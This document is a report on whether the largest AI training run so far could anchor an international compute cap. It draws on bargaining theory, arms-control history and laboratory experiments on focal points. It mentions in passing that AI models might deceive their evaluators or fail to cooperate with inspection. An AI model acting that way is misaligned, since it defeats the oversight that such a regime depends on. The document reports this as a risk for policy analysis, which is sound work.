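# The current frontier as a focal point in negotiating an international AI compute cap

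## What has to be agreed, and what "the current level" means

An international compute cap would be an agreement among states on the largest amount of computation that anyone may use to train a single AI system. Supporters argue that the most dangerous systems would come from very large training runs, and that states can check on these runs more easily than on most other things AI developers do. One candidate for the limit is the current frontier, meaning the training compute of the largest run completed so far. It is an open question whether states would agree on that limit more easily than on another, and no government is publicly negotiating a cap that would test this. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from bargaining theory, laboratory experiments, the history of arms control and the figures in published AI proposals and laws.

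### What a cap would count

Developers produce an AI model by training it. Computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and each round of adjustment takes a lot of arithmetic. One arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

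That total depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. If 10,000 chips each perform 4×10^14 operations a second for 100 days, together they perform about 3.5×10^25 FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, so a cap on FLOP differs from a cap on the size of a data centre. It also differs from a cap on a country's total computing, since a country could train any number of systems as long as each one stayed under the limit.

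People write these totals in powers of ten because they vary so much between models. 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts the leading models of late 2026 at roughly 10^27, but gives no basis for the estimate. If both figures are about right, the gap is a factor of 250. On that scale, the difference between 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 hardly matters, but a dispute over whether the exponent is 24 or 25 does.

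### Why an input and not a capability

People worry about what AI systems can do, so a limit on capabilities might seem more direct than a limit on compute. Several proposals from 2026 take this approach. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean control over when developers build systems above a specified capability level. The AI company Anthropic drafted a US bill based on expected harm. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model, with a judge's approval, if there were an imminent risk of it killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

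A capability limit between rival states is hard to enforce because nobody can say in advance how much training produces a dangerous model, and a test can show that a model exceeds the limit only after it has been built. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a single cluster of a few chips to run. Its weights are also easy to copy, so a state that deleted a forbidden model might be unable to prove to its rivals that no copy survived. Evaluators would also have to work inside the developer's premises, on a system that may not cooperate. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a Chinese government-backed safety framework already lists models that deceive their evaluators among the risks.

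Inspectors can estimate training compute from the outside, before or during a run. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, describe how. States would first locate existing AI chips using supply-chain records, intelligence and data on electricity use. They would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few factories make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones.

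Barnett, a co-author of that draft, acknowledges that the scheme could fail if smugglers hid chips, developers spread one training run over many small clusters, or governments refused to open their military data centres. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task, which uses no training FLOP.

The deeper weakness of an input limit is that algorithmic progress lets developers reach a given capability with fewer FLOP. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year.

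So a capability that takes 5×10^26 FLOP today might take about 1.7×10^26 a year from now on the low estimate, and less than 10^25 on the high one. Developers could therefore keep building better systems under a fixed cap, so Scher and colleagues propose that states also restrict some AI research.

### Many acceptable numbers, and no agreement on one

Scher and colleagues suggest a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP but treat the figure as negotiable. That is realistic, because the technology doesn't determine a single correct value.

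Suppose two states both fear an unrestrained race, and each would prefer any ceiling between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP to no ceiling. That is their bargaining range, the set of levels that every party prefers to no agreement. One state is more afraid of accidents and wants a ceiling near the bottom, while the other has more to gain commercially from large models and wants one near the top. Each would accept the other's figure rather than have no agreement, but each has a reason to hold out in the hope that the other will give way first. If both hold out too long, the talks collapse, leaving both with an outcome they like less than any ceiling in the range.

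Agreeing on the level of the cap is a different problem from the one usually raised in discussions of an AI slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes companies and countries that might all be safer if everyone slowed down, but that would each lose by slowing down alone. Verification helps with that problem, since each party can restrain itself once it can see that the others are doing the same, but it doesn't settle where to set the cap. The parties might converge on a level through a focal point, which is an outcome that each bargainer expects the others to expect, usually because it stands out. The case for the current frontier is that it may stand out in this way.

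All of this assumes that a bargaining range exists. If one of the governments would rather have no limit than any limit, the range is empty, and a number's prominence makes no difference.

### Three things called "the status quo"

People often say that a freeze would preserve the status quo. That can mean the level that developers have reached, the trend of growth, or the absence of rules, and these lead to very different policies. Suppose that the largest run so far took 5×10^26 FLOP and that the size of the largest run grows fourfold each year.

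The largest run so far used 5×10^26 FLOP. A cap at that level would allow more runs of that size but none larger. The agreement would also have to specify the date at which "the current level" is measured, because the level could rise during negotiations. If talks last two years and nobody holds back in the meantime, the largest run at signature would be 8×10^27 FLOP, sixteen times what it was at the start.

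Someone who takes the status quo to be the trend sees fourfold growth a year as normal. Companies order chips and build data centres expecting it to continue. Against that trend, a cap at 5×10^26 is a deep cut, because after two years it allows one-sixteenth of what companies had planned for. A government that wanted to preserve the trend, or slow it slightly, would ask for a limit on the growth rate rather than a fixed ceiling.

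No treaty currently limits the size of a training run. If the parties fail to agree, that will remain the case and training runs will keep growing.

In many negotiations, the current level is also what the parties get if they fail to agree. If two countries can't agree on a new tariff, the old one stays in force, so a government that is content with it can refuse to sign. But a government can't keep training compute at today's level by refusing to sign a cap, so any appeal the current frontier has for negotiators must come from something other than being the default outcome.

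### One ceiling for everyone, or a freeze for each

Negotiators who agreed to stop "at the current level" would still have to decide whose level they meant. Suppose the leading country's largest training run used 5×10^26 FLOP and a rival's used 5×10^25. A common ceiling would set one maximum for every country, here 5×10^26, and the rival could scale up to it. An own-level freeze would hold each country at the level it had already reached, so the rival would have to stay at 5×10^25.

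| Outcome | Leader's largest run (FLOP) | Rival's largest run (FLOP) | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling, once the rival has caught up | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | none |
| Own-level freeze | 5×10^26 | 5×10^25 | tenfold |
| No agreement, after two years of fourfold growth | 8×10^27 | 8×10^26 | tenfold |

With growth of fourfold a year, the rival would need about 20 months to close the gap under a common ceiling, and the leader could not scale up its training during that time. Barnett's version of the regime would let the leader keep running existing systems that are not catastrophically dangerous, but its advantage in the scale of new training would disappear. An own-level freeze would preserve that advantage indefinitely, so the leader would have reason to favor it and the rival would have reason to refuse.

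The freeze is also poorly suited to a treaty meant for the whole world. A country whose largest run used 10^23 FLOP would have to accept a permanent limit 5,000 times lower than the leader's, and a country that had trained nothing would have to accept a limit of roughly zero. Scher and colleagues want nearly every state to join, and their draft uses a common ceiling. They list the loss of the American lead among its drawbacks.

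Permission to catch up matters less to a country that cannot get the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Combined with such export controls, a common ceiling could work much like an own-level freeze, at least for some years. A rival that understood this would probably want to negotiate chip access and the ceiling together.

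Strictly speaking, a cap at the current frontier is a single ceiling for all parties, set at the leader's current level.

### Where the politics stood in late 2026

Interest in slowing AI development grew quickly in the second half of 2026, but hardly any of it concerned a specific limit. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them had signed by Axios' count. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by Lifland and colleagues). They were asking for the means to control development, a step that comes before choosing a limit.

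Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. According to Zhao in The Indian Express, he proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with continuing access to training, and that checkpoints take effect when a model shows specified dangerous capabilities. The trigger is again a capability rather than an amount of compute. Amodei also wanted to block chip sales to China and preserve the American lead. A common ceiling at the frontier would erode that lead. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Amodei conceded that a verifiable US–China limit might be unachievable, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown.

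On 25 September, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The preparatory talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, said in November that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

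Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The dialogue's next formal exchange was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it is unclear whether it took place or what resulted.

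As far as public reporting shows, no government has proposed a numerical cap on training compute, in this dialogue or elsewhere. In American politics, FLOP figures come up as thresholds for safety rules, and developers could still train past them if they followed the rules. EconoTimes reported that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, criticised a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of November, saying that safety rules starting at that size would burden smaller developers.

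## Bargaining theory: why an existing level can settle a dispute over numbers

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why parties who would all accept many different numbers struggle to agree on one, and what can help them. His explanation is the main theoretical reason to expect negotiators to settle on an existing level.

### A range with no resting place

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) considers the part of a negotiation in which more for one side means less for the other. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house and the seller would accept as little as $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale. If the buyer offers $17,000 and calls it final, the seller has no reason to believe him, because she knows he would pay more rather than lose the house. Likewise, he has no reason to believe her if she calls $19,000 final. Schelling wrote that "there is no resting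 place," because at every price in the range at least one of them would give way if necessary, and the other knows it.

The bargaining ends when one side makes a final concession because it expects the other side not to concede. But whether the other side concedes depends on what it expects the first side to do, and so on without end. The two sides could know each other's interests perfectly and still fail to agree.

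A party can settle such a dispute by limiting its own ability to concede. Schelling's house buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Governments do something similar when they negotiate under a law that they can't change in time, or stir up a public that would punish a concession. The danger is that both sides do this at once. If the US Senate announced that it would ratify no ceiling below the largest American run, and Beijing promised its public a ceiling no higher than the largest Chinese run, the talks would fail even though both governments wanted a deal.

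Four years later, Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described another way for bargainers to reach agreement, which doesn't require either side to commit itself irrevocably. The chain of expectations stops if there is a point at which each side expects the other to stand firm, and knows that the other expects the same of it. This point has to be both prominent and unique. If a department store has three lost-and-found desks, a couple who lose each other there may both think of going to the lost-and-found but choose different desks.

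A negotiator also needs a reason to stop at one position rather than the next. If he has been demanding 60 per cent and falls back to 50, he can plausibly hold there. If he falls back to 49, the other side will assume he will keep conceding. He can defend 50 by asking, "If not here, where?", even though there may be no deep reason for stopping there.

Game theorists put this in terms of Nash equilibrium, in which each party's strategy is the best response to the others' strategies. If each government expects the other to insist on 3×10^26 FLOP, the best response is to accept 3×10^26. The same is true of 4×10^26 and every other figure in the bargaining range, so all of them are equilibria. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes the focal-point effect as a way of selecting among equilibria. Anything in the parties' shared history, culture or surroundings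 that draws attention to one equilibrium can lead everyone to expect it, which makes it rational for everyone to act accordingly. The effect can select only among figures inside the bargaining range.

### Why negotiators who can talk still need a focal point

Focal points seem to be for people who can't communicate. Two friends who want to meet and don't care where can settle on a place with one phone call. Diplomats can talk for years, so it isn't obvious why they should need a conspicuous number.

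Schelling argues that talk lets negotiators make proposals but doesn't make them credible. Everyone at the table knows that a negotiator would say "this is as far as I go" whether or not it was true. The parties therefore still have to form matching expectations about where each will stop.

He supported this with the outcomes of real bargains and with informal tests. Long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares, in shares proportional to some common measure, or in whatever shares the parties had agreed on in an earlier, unrelated negotiation. The governments that paid for UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas and ended up with 1 per cent of gross national product each. (The United States had preferred this formula from the start, as Schelling noted, so power may explain some of the result.) In the tests, people who could not communicate often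 converged on the same answer even when it favoured one of them. He admitted that neither kind of evidence would be convincing alone. The tests show that people can coordinate their expectations on a detail of the situation, and the real bargains suggest that something similar happens when people can talk.

Schelling thought that focal points might be the main influence in silent bargaining and at least one of the important influences in open bargaining, but he didn't claim that negotiators who talk will choose the same point as those who can't. Schuessler (2019), in *Focality and Salience in Negotiations*, comes to a similar view. Communication can guide parties towards agreement, but they can also use it to distract, deceive or keep a dispute going, so it doesn't guarantee coordination. Schuessler also notes that the standard theory concerns games that people play once, while real negotiations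 consist of many decisions spread over time. This second point is serious for a compute cap, because governments that can trade chip access or inspection rights against the ceiling have ways of settling that Schelling's players lacked. The more they can trade, the less they need the number to stand out.

Schelling illustrated the argument with two armies on a map crossed by a single river. Each commander wants as much territory as possible, but both want to avoid a battle. If one army retreats to the river, both sides will expect it to make a stand there. If it retreats further, the enemy will have no other line at which to expect it to stop. The river also helps the advancing army, which can push its opponent back that far without appearing to want everything. The river may be an unfair boundary and may not be the best place to defend, but each commander can see it and knows that the other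 can too.

Schelling thought that such limits had to differ from the alternatives in kind, not degree. In the Second World War the belligerents kept to "no gas", and he doubted that they could have kept to "some gas", because they would have had to agree how much, where and against whom. In Korea, it was easier for the United States to use no nuclear weapons than it would have been for the two sides to agree on a maximum size for them.

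The largest completed training run marks a difference in kind, because developers have trained systems of every size up to that level but none above it. Other limits on training compute seem to be the sort Schelling distrusted, since 3×10^26 FLOP differs from 4×10^26 only in amount. The current frontier is therefore the best candidate for a focal point on the compute scale.

### Four reasons for stopping where things stand

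People who call a freeze "natural" may have any of four mechanisms in mind, and some support a compute cap at the frontier better than others.

Salience, the mechanism Schelling himself proposed, changes only the parties' expectations. Each party still wants what it wanted before, but can better predict where the other will stop conceding. This requires each party to notice the level and know that the other has noticed it too.

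Loss aversion changes how much the parties value each outcome. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, not by their total wealth, and that a loss hurts considerably more than a gain of the same size pleases. Kahneman (1992) applied the idea to negotiation, treating reference points as the standards by which bargainers judge offers. *Overcoming the Loss Aversion Obstacle in Negotiation* (Livneh, 2020) describes how each side feels its own concessions more keenly than the other side's, so a trade that looks even to an outsider looks like a bad deal to both.

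If governments measure losses from the level they have already reached, the current frontier is the lowest common ceiling that imposes no loss on any of them. A lower ceiling would require the leader to give up a scale of training it has already achieved. But people can also measure losses from what they expected to have, and companies that had planned for continued growth would then count a ceiling at today's level as a loss.

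Precedent and a sense of entitlement can also favour an existing level. Schelling argues that precedents influence negotiations far more than their logical or legal force would justify. One strike settlement becomes the pattern for the next, and peacemakers return to old boundaries whether or not these still make sense. Myerson uses a small game to show how possession can become a recognised right. Two people can each claim an object or defer. If one claims and the other defers, the claimant gets 9 and the other gets 0. If both claim, they fight and each loses 1, and if both defer, neither gets anything. Once everyone expects the person in possession to claim and the other to defer, neither can do better by acting differently, whatever they think about who deserves the object.

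This mechanism supports an own-level freeze better than a common ceiling, because each country possesses only the level it has reached. The current frontier is also a weak precedent, because the size of the largest training run reflects how much one developer was willing to spend. It is not evidence that two states can both accept a limit at that level, as a boundary they had respected for decades would be.

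The remaining mechanism is the lack of another obvious place to stop. If a party retreats past the river, the other side can ask why it should not concede more. Training compute has other obvious stopping places, because people quote it in powers of ten. A negotiator who gives up on 5×10^26 can hold firm at 10^26 or 10^27, so this mechanism supports the frontier less than it supports the river.

### What payoffs alone would choose

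In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to the bargaining problem that does not rely on prominence. He required the outcome to meet four conditions. No other possible outcome should be better for both parties. If their positions are identical, they should gain equally. The result should not depend on the units used to measure each party's benefits. And removing an option the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice.

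The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the option that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the no-agreement outcome. This rule is Nash's bargaining solution, which is distinct from the Nash equilibrium. It depends only on the payoffs and the no-agreement outcome, so it makes no difference what level the parties have reached or which numbers are round.

An example shows how much this leaves undecided. Let the ceiling be 10^x FLOP, and suppose the leader gains x − 25 from an agreement, the rival gains 28 − x, and each gets 0 without one. The leader wants a high ceiling because it could soon use the extra compute, while the rival wants a low one because it would have less catching up to do. Both gain from any ceiling with x between 25 and 28. The current frontier is 5×10^26 FLOP, or x = 26.7.

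| Ceiling (FLOP) | x | Leader's gain | Rival's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 26.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 3.2×10^26 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 5×10^26 (current frontier) | 26.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.21 |
| 10^27 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |

The payoffs favour the middle of the range only slightly. Nash's solution is 26.5, where the product of the parties' gains is 2.25. The product is less than 2 per cent lower at the frontier (2.21) and about 11 per cent lower at either neighbouring power of ten (2.00).

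The rival only slightly prefers a cap of 10^26.5 to one at the frontier. If the leader proposes the frontier, the rival can accept and gain 1.3, or hold out for 10^26.5 and gain 1.5 if it succeeds. If failure would wreck the talks and leave the rival with no gain, holding out is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below about 13 per cent. If the leader instead proposed 10^27, holding out for 10^26.5 would be worthwhile at a risk of up to a third.

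The parties are also unlikely to know the payoffs this precisely, since each has reason to hide how far it would go. If the rival's true limit were 28.4 instead of 28, Nash's solution would be 26.7, which is the frontier. Negotiators would face much more uncertainty than that, and nothing else makes 3.2×10^26 stand out. When the payoffs differ so little between the candidates, the parties can settle on the more salient one.

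The no-agreement outcome has a larger effect. Suppose an unrestrained race would hurt the rival more than the example assumes, so that no agreement is worth −1 to it. The rival would then accept anything up to 29, and Nash's solution would rise to 27. The party that fears failure more ends up with a ceiling closer to what the other wants, even though the frontier hasn't moved. If governments differ greatly in how much they fear a race, that difference could easily outweigh the pull of an existing level.

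Loss aversion can be included in the same calculation because it changes the payoffs. Suppose the leader takes the frontier as its reference point and counts every step below it double. A ceiling of 26.5 is then worth 1.3 to the leader instead of 1.5, and the product there falls from 2.25 to 1.95. The product is now highest at exactly 26.7, the frontier. This happens whenever the leader gives losses more than about 1.3 times their ordinary weight. In this example, then, fairly mild loss aversion would put the ceiling at the frontier even if the number had no prominence.

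The result depends on two favourable assumptions: the frontier starts near the middle of the range, and each tenfold step is worth the same amount to each party. A government that believed danger began abruptly at a particular scale would have very different payoffs, and would find little appeal in an existing level above that scale.

### Several points that stand out at once

*Focal Points in Negotiation* (Schuessler and van der Rijt, 2019) collects studies of how conspicuous outcomes affect real diplomacy. In one chapter, Jonas Brown and I. William Zartman say that a focal point is unique and has the simplicity of a round number or a mountain range. It also has some moral force, because it doesn't heavily favour one side, and nobody can improve on it in its own terms. For example, no division is more equal than half and half. They reserve "focal" for a point that stands out alone, and call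 a conspicuous point with competitors "salient".

The current frontier meets some of these conditions better than others. "No larger than the largest so far" is a simple rule, although the figure it produces may not be round. At any date there is one largest run, so the rule gives a unique answer if the parties agree on the date and on what counts as training. Its fairness is debatable, because everyone faces the same limit but only the leader has to stop at once. As a rule for stopping at the present level, it is hard to improve on, because any other figure either allows larger runs or requires a return to smaller ones.

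The frontier is therefore salient, but it may not be the only level that is. In the worked example, 10^26 and 10^27 both stand out as round numbers, and each party has a favourite. Brown and Zartman give two cases of what can follow. During South Africa's transition, the National Party wanted to require a 75 per cent vote on one important point, and the African National Congress (ANC) wanted 66 per cent. The National Party came down to 70, the ANC refused to move, and they settled on 66. In the talks on a nuclear test ban, the United States wanted inspections to require a simple majority of a council, or 26 members, while China wanted two-thirds, or 34. They settled on "at least 30", which is halfway between the two and has no principle behind it.

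Splitting the difference is a familiar rule, but it doesn't give a unique answer here. Halfway between 10^26 and 10^27 is 5.5×10^26 if the negotiators count FLOP, and 3.2×10^26 if they count powers of ten. The first figure is very close to the frontier, so a leader would have reason to insist on it. Brown and Zartman add that the rule may not end the bargaining, because if one side offers the midpoint as a final compromise, the other can propose splitting the difference again, between that offer and its own opening position.

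Parties also need to notice the same thing. Janssen (1997), in *Focal Points*, describes a model by the game theorist Michael Bacharach in which two people try to choose the same one of ten wooden blocks without talking. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red, and one of the red ones has a wavy grain that is easy to miss. If both people choose yellow, they have a one-in-two chance of matching. Because the wavy block is unique, choosing it gives better odds, but only if the other person is more likely than not to have spotted the grain. In a negotiation over compute, everyone can see that 10^26 is a round number. The frontier is more distinctive, but like the wavy block, it works only if each government is confident that the other has the same training run in mind.

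Negotiators can influence what stands out. Schelling thought that much of their skill lay in framing the question before the formal talks began, because the frame determines which answer seems obvious. A leader might describe the talks as being about a "freeze", which suggests today's level. A government more worried about accidents might ask for a "safe level", which suggests something lower. A party that dislikes the obvious answer can also make it less clear, for example by introducing several of the many possible definitions of "training compute".

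In his chapter on arms control in Schuessler and van der Rijt's book, Mikhail Troitskiy finds that numerical focal points have not been in great demand, because negotiators can settle the figures fairly easily once they agree on the underlying principle. The harder disputes are between principles that each sound fair, such as equal cuts and equal final levels. The choice between a common ceiling and an own-level freeze is a dispute of this type. If he is right, governments that had agreed on a common ceiling at "the present level" would already have resolved the harder dispute, and a prominent number would do little to help governments still divided over that principle.

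A more general difficulty with the theory is that an ingenious person can find a reason why almost any outcome was the conspicuous one. Janssen repeats a warning, from researchers who tested the theory, that an appeal to salience may be only a rationalisation after the event. Attempts to derive focal points from rational choice alone have not removed the problem. If one of two options stands out, the other also stands out as the only one that doesn't, and the players can't work out by logic alone which kind of distinction to use. Analysts can use the theory to identify the current frontier as a plausible focal point before talks begin, but they can learn how strongly it would attract bargainers only by observing real ones.

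### A river that moves

Unlike a river, the training frontier moves during negotiations. Suppose that in the worked example the largest run grows fivefold a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. The exponent then rises by 0.7 each year, from 26.7 when the talks begin to 27.4 after one year and 28.1 after two.

After one year, a cap at the current frontier would give the leader 2.4 and the rival 0.6. The rival would still prefer that to nothing, but it would be getting less than half of what it could have had at the start. After about 22 months the frontier passes 28 and leaves the bargaining range. From then on the rival would prefer no agreement, and the current level has lost any power to settle the dispute. With the fourfold growth used in earlier illustrations, this would take about 26 months. (The range might shift too, if either government changed its mind about the danger in the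 meantime.)

Over the same period, loss aversion becomes a weaker reason to settle at the frontier. If the leader still counts losses double after a year, Nash's solution is 27.1, far above the original 26.5 but below the frontier, because the rival now has so little left to gain. The leader still does better from this bargain than from the one it could have struck a year earlier. A leader that expected the parties to settle at or near the current level would therefore have a reason to prolong the talks while training quickly, though if it delayed too long there would be no deal.

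Brown and Zartman's account of the law of the sea shows how a prominent number can stop serving as a focal point. Britain and other maritime powers had long favoured a limit of three miles for territorial waters. When a UN conference in 1958 failed to agree on a limit, four Middle Eastern states claimed twelve miles on their own and Iceland claimed a twelve-mile fishing zone. By the next conference, in 1960, these claims had made three miles unworkable as a focal point, although the states that wanted it had not changed their view of its merits.

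Negotiators could set the ceiling at the largest run completed by a fixed date, such as the day the talks opened. The figure would then stay at 26.7, inside the range. But if developers went on training during the talks, the figure would no longer separate the scales that had been reached from those that had not. After a year there would be runs five times larger, so the leader would have to give up a scale it had already reached. Its loss aversion would then make it less willing to accept the cap. To keep both advantages, the parties would first have to agree to an interim halt while they negotiated.

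The most serious problem with using the current frontier as a focal point is that training runs keep growing unless somebody stops them. When two armies have stopped at a river, each can preserve the line by staying put, and habit, caution and the difficulty of doing anything new help keep it there. In one of Schelling's tests, players tended to leave a mark where they found it, apparently because leaving it alone was more obvious than changing it. To hold the training frontier still, governments would have to pass laws, send inspectors and stop companies from using chips they have already bought, so inertia works against a cap at that level.

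## Experiments: how strongly focal points and prior positions move bargainers

Experimenters can measure a focal point's influence by giving some people a bargaining problem with a conspicuous answer and others the same problem without one. They have found a weaker influence than Schelling expected, mainly because it declines when people can see who gains from the conspicuous answer.

### Schelling's marked sheet

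One of Schelling's informal experiments in the 1950s came close to testing whether people settle on the status quo. He described two players, one with a sheet of paper marked "X" and the other with a blank sheet. Without talking, the first could leave the X or erase it, and the second could leave the sheet blank or write an X. If exactly one sheet ended up with an X, its holder would get $3 and the other player $2. Otherwise, neither would get anything.

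The players succeeded if both did nothing or if both made a change, which would move the X and the larger prize to the other player. Of the 22 people who had the X, 18 left it alone. Of the 19 with the blank sheet, 14 left it blank, although this meant settling for $2. Two people drawn at random from these groups would have succeeded about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for pairs who guessed. Schelling attributed this to the status quo being more obvious than change.

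This is weak evidence. Schelling himself called his sample of about forty people informal, and he reported no comparison group. The X also singled out its holder, and leaving it alone took no effort, so people may have been responding to either of these. In a similar test, one player gained more if both chose "heads" and the other if both chose "tails". On one side 16 of 22 players chose heads, and on the other 15 of 22 did. The habit of saying "heads" before "tails" therefore worked nearly as well as the status quo, and the groups were too small to tell the two effects apart.

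Another of Schelling's tests shows how easily added information can weaken a focal point. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to split a $25 tax without consulting each other. Twelve of the 16 respondents divided it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most split the tax equally instead. Negotiators would hear the size of the largest training run alongside chip counts, budgets and test scores, so it might lose its influence in the same way.

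### What a conflict of interest does

In an experiment by Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), two players each chose between options labelled X and Y, and earned money only if they chose the same one. When both options paid each player $5, 76 per cent chose X, according to Isoni, Sugden and Zheng's survey *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (2020). At that rate, two players drawn at random would have matched 64 per cent of the time.

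The experimenters then made one option pay $5.10 to the first player and $5 to the second, and the other option the reverse. Only 52 per cent now chose X, and the matching rate fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from tossing coins. When they raised the larger payment to $6 and then $10, the matching rate was 46 and then 47 per cent.

The pairs failed in two ways. With the larger gaps, most players chose whichever option paid them more, so their choices didn't match. With the ten-cent gap, the players who stood to earn more from X were less likely to choose it than the players who stood to earn less. Someone who expects the other player to go for the extra ten cents does better by giving way, but if both reason like this, their choices still don't match.

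Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui (2013), in *Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems*, got better results from a task that looked more like bargaining. Each player saw a grid with a "base" for each player and some discs worth money. The players claimed discs without seeing each other's claims. If they both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed. In some games one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In the control games the discs were equally far from both bases. Distance did not affect a disc's value in any game.

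The survey by Isoni and colleagues gives the share of the available money that randomly paired players could expect to collect:

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Discs equally far from both | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% | 47% | 38 |
| £6 and £5 | 65% | 49% | 16 |
| £8 and £3 | 51% | 46% | 6 |
| £10 and £1 | 37% | 35% | 2 (not significant) |

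A cue, a detail that makes one outcome stand out without changing what anyone earns, still helped when the players' interests conflicted. But it helped less than half as much once one disc was worth £1 more than the other, and hardly at all when the values were very unequal. In the previous section's worked example, ceilings of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP each gave one party twice the other's gain. Governments' gains and laboratory earnings aren't on the same scale, but that two-to-one ratio falls between the ratios in the games where the cue added 16 points and 6 points.

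A cue on the grid still worked when payoffs differed by £1, but a label failed when they differed by only ten cents. To explain this, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2025), in *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, point to several differences between the designs. Crawford's players chose between complete distributions, such as "P1 receives $5.10 and P2 receives $5", so the inequality was part of every option. The X was an arbitrary tag attached to one of these options. On the grid, each player claimed an object and thought mainly about what it was worth to them. The cue connected a particular player with a particular disc, which may have brought ownership to mind.

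A ceiling on training compute shares features with both designs. The current frontier is less arbitrary than a letter because somebody has already reached it. But negotiators would be choosing one number for everyone, as Crawford's players did, and each delegation would have already analyzed what that number meant for both sides.

The 2025 experiment also tested whether people who follow a cue are guessing the other player's move and responding to it, or using "team reasoning", in which each player asks what the two of them should do and then does their part. The experimenters changed the rules so that players who claimed the same disc lost only that disc. Claiming every disc then earned a player at least as much as claiming only some, whatever the other player did. Yet in most of the 24 games, more than half of the 100 participants claimed only some of the discs, and most of those who did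 so claimed one of the most equal shares available, usually of the nearer discs. The proportion who claimed everything ranged from 35 to 63 per cent. Many people therefore look for a joint solution, but a negotiator could not count on the other side doing the same.

### Seeing who gains

Conflict over which outcome to choose usually comes with unequal payoffs. *The Pizza Night Game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates their effects. A couple want to meet for dinner but can't communicate. In the standard version, they choose between pizza, which she prefers, and curry, which he prefers. In the new version, they choose between two pizza places, so she enjoys the meal more wherever they meet. Pairs agreed more often in the new version than in the standard one, even when one player got 17 and the other 4, but less often than when payoffs were equal. Unequal payoffs therefore reduced agreement,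 but conflict over which outcome to choose reduced it more.

A common ceiling involves both problems. If one country would benefit more from any ceiling, the other might accept that inequality. But raising or lowering the ceiling also helps one side at the other's expense, and this conflict disrupts agreement most.

Real bargainers don't know each other's interests as precisely as players in a laboratory do. If focal points weaken because players can see that their interests conflict, hiding the payoffs might restore them. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) tested this on the grid with 118 students in *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining*. In one set of games, each player would earn £10 from one disc and £11 from the other, and the experimenters varied how much the players knew about which disc was worth which amount. The table shows how often randomly matched players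 would have made compatible claims in these games and in one where both discs were worth the same.

| What the players knew | One disc near each base | Discs equally far from both |
|---|---|---|
| Both discs were worth £10 to both players | 80% | 48% |
| Both players preferred the same disc, and knew it | 58% | 47% |
| Each knew only which disc was worth more to them | 52% | 48% |
| Neither knew which disc was worth more to anyone | 64% | 50% |

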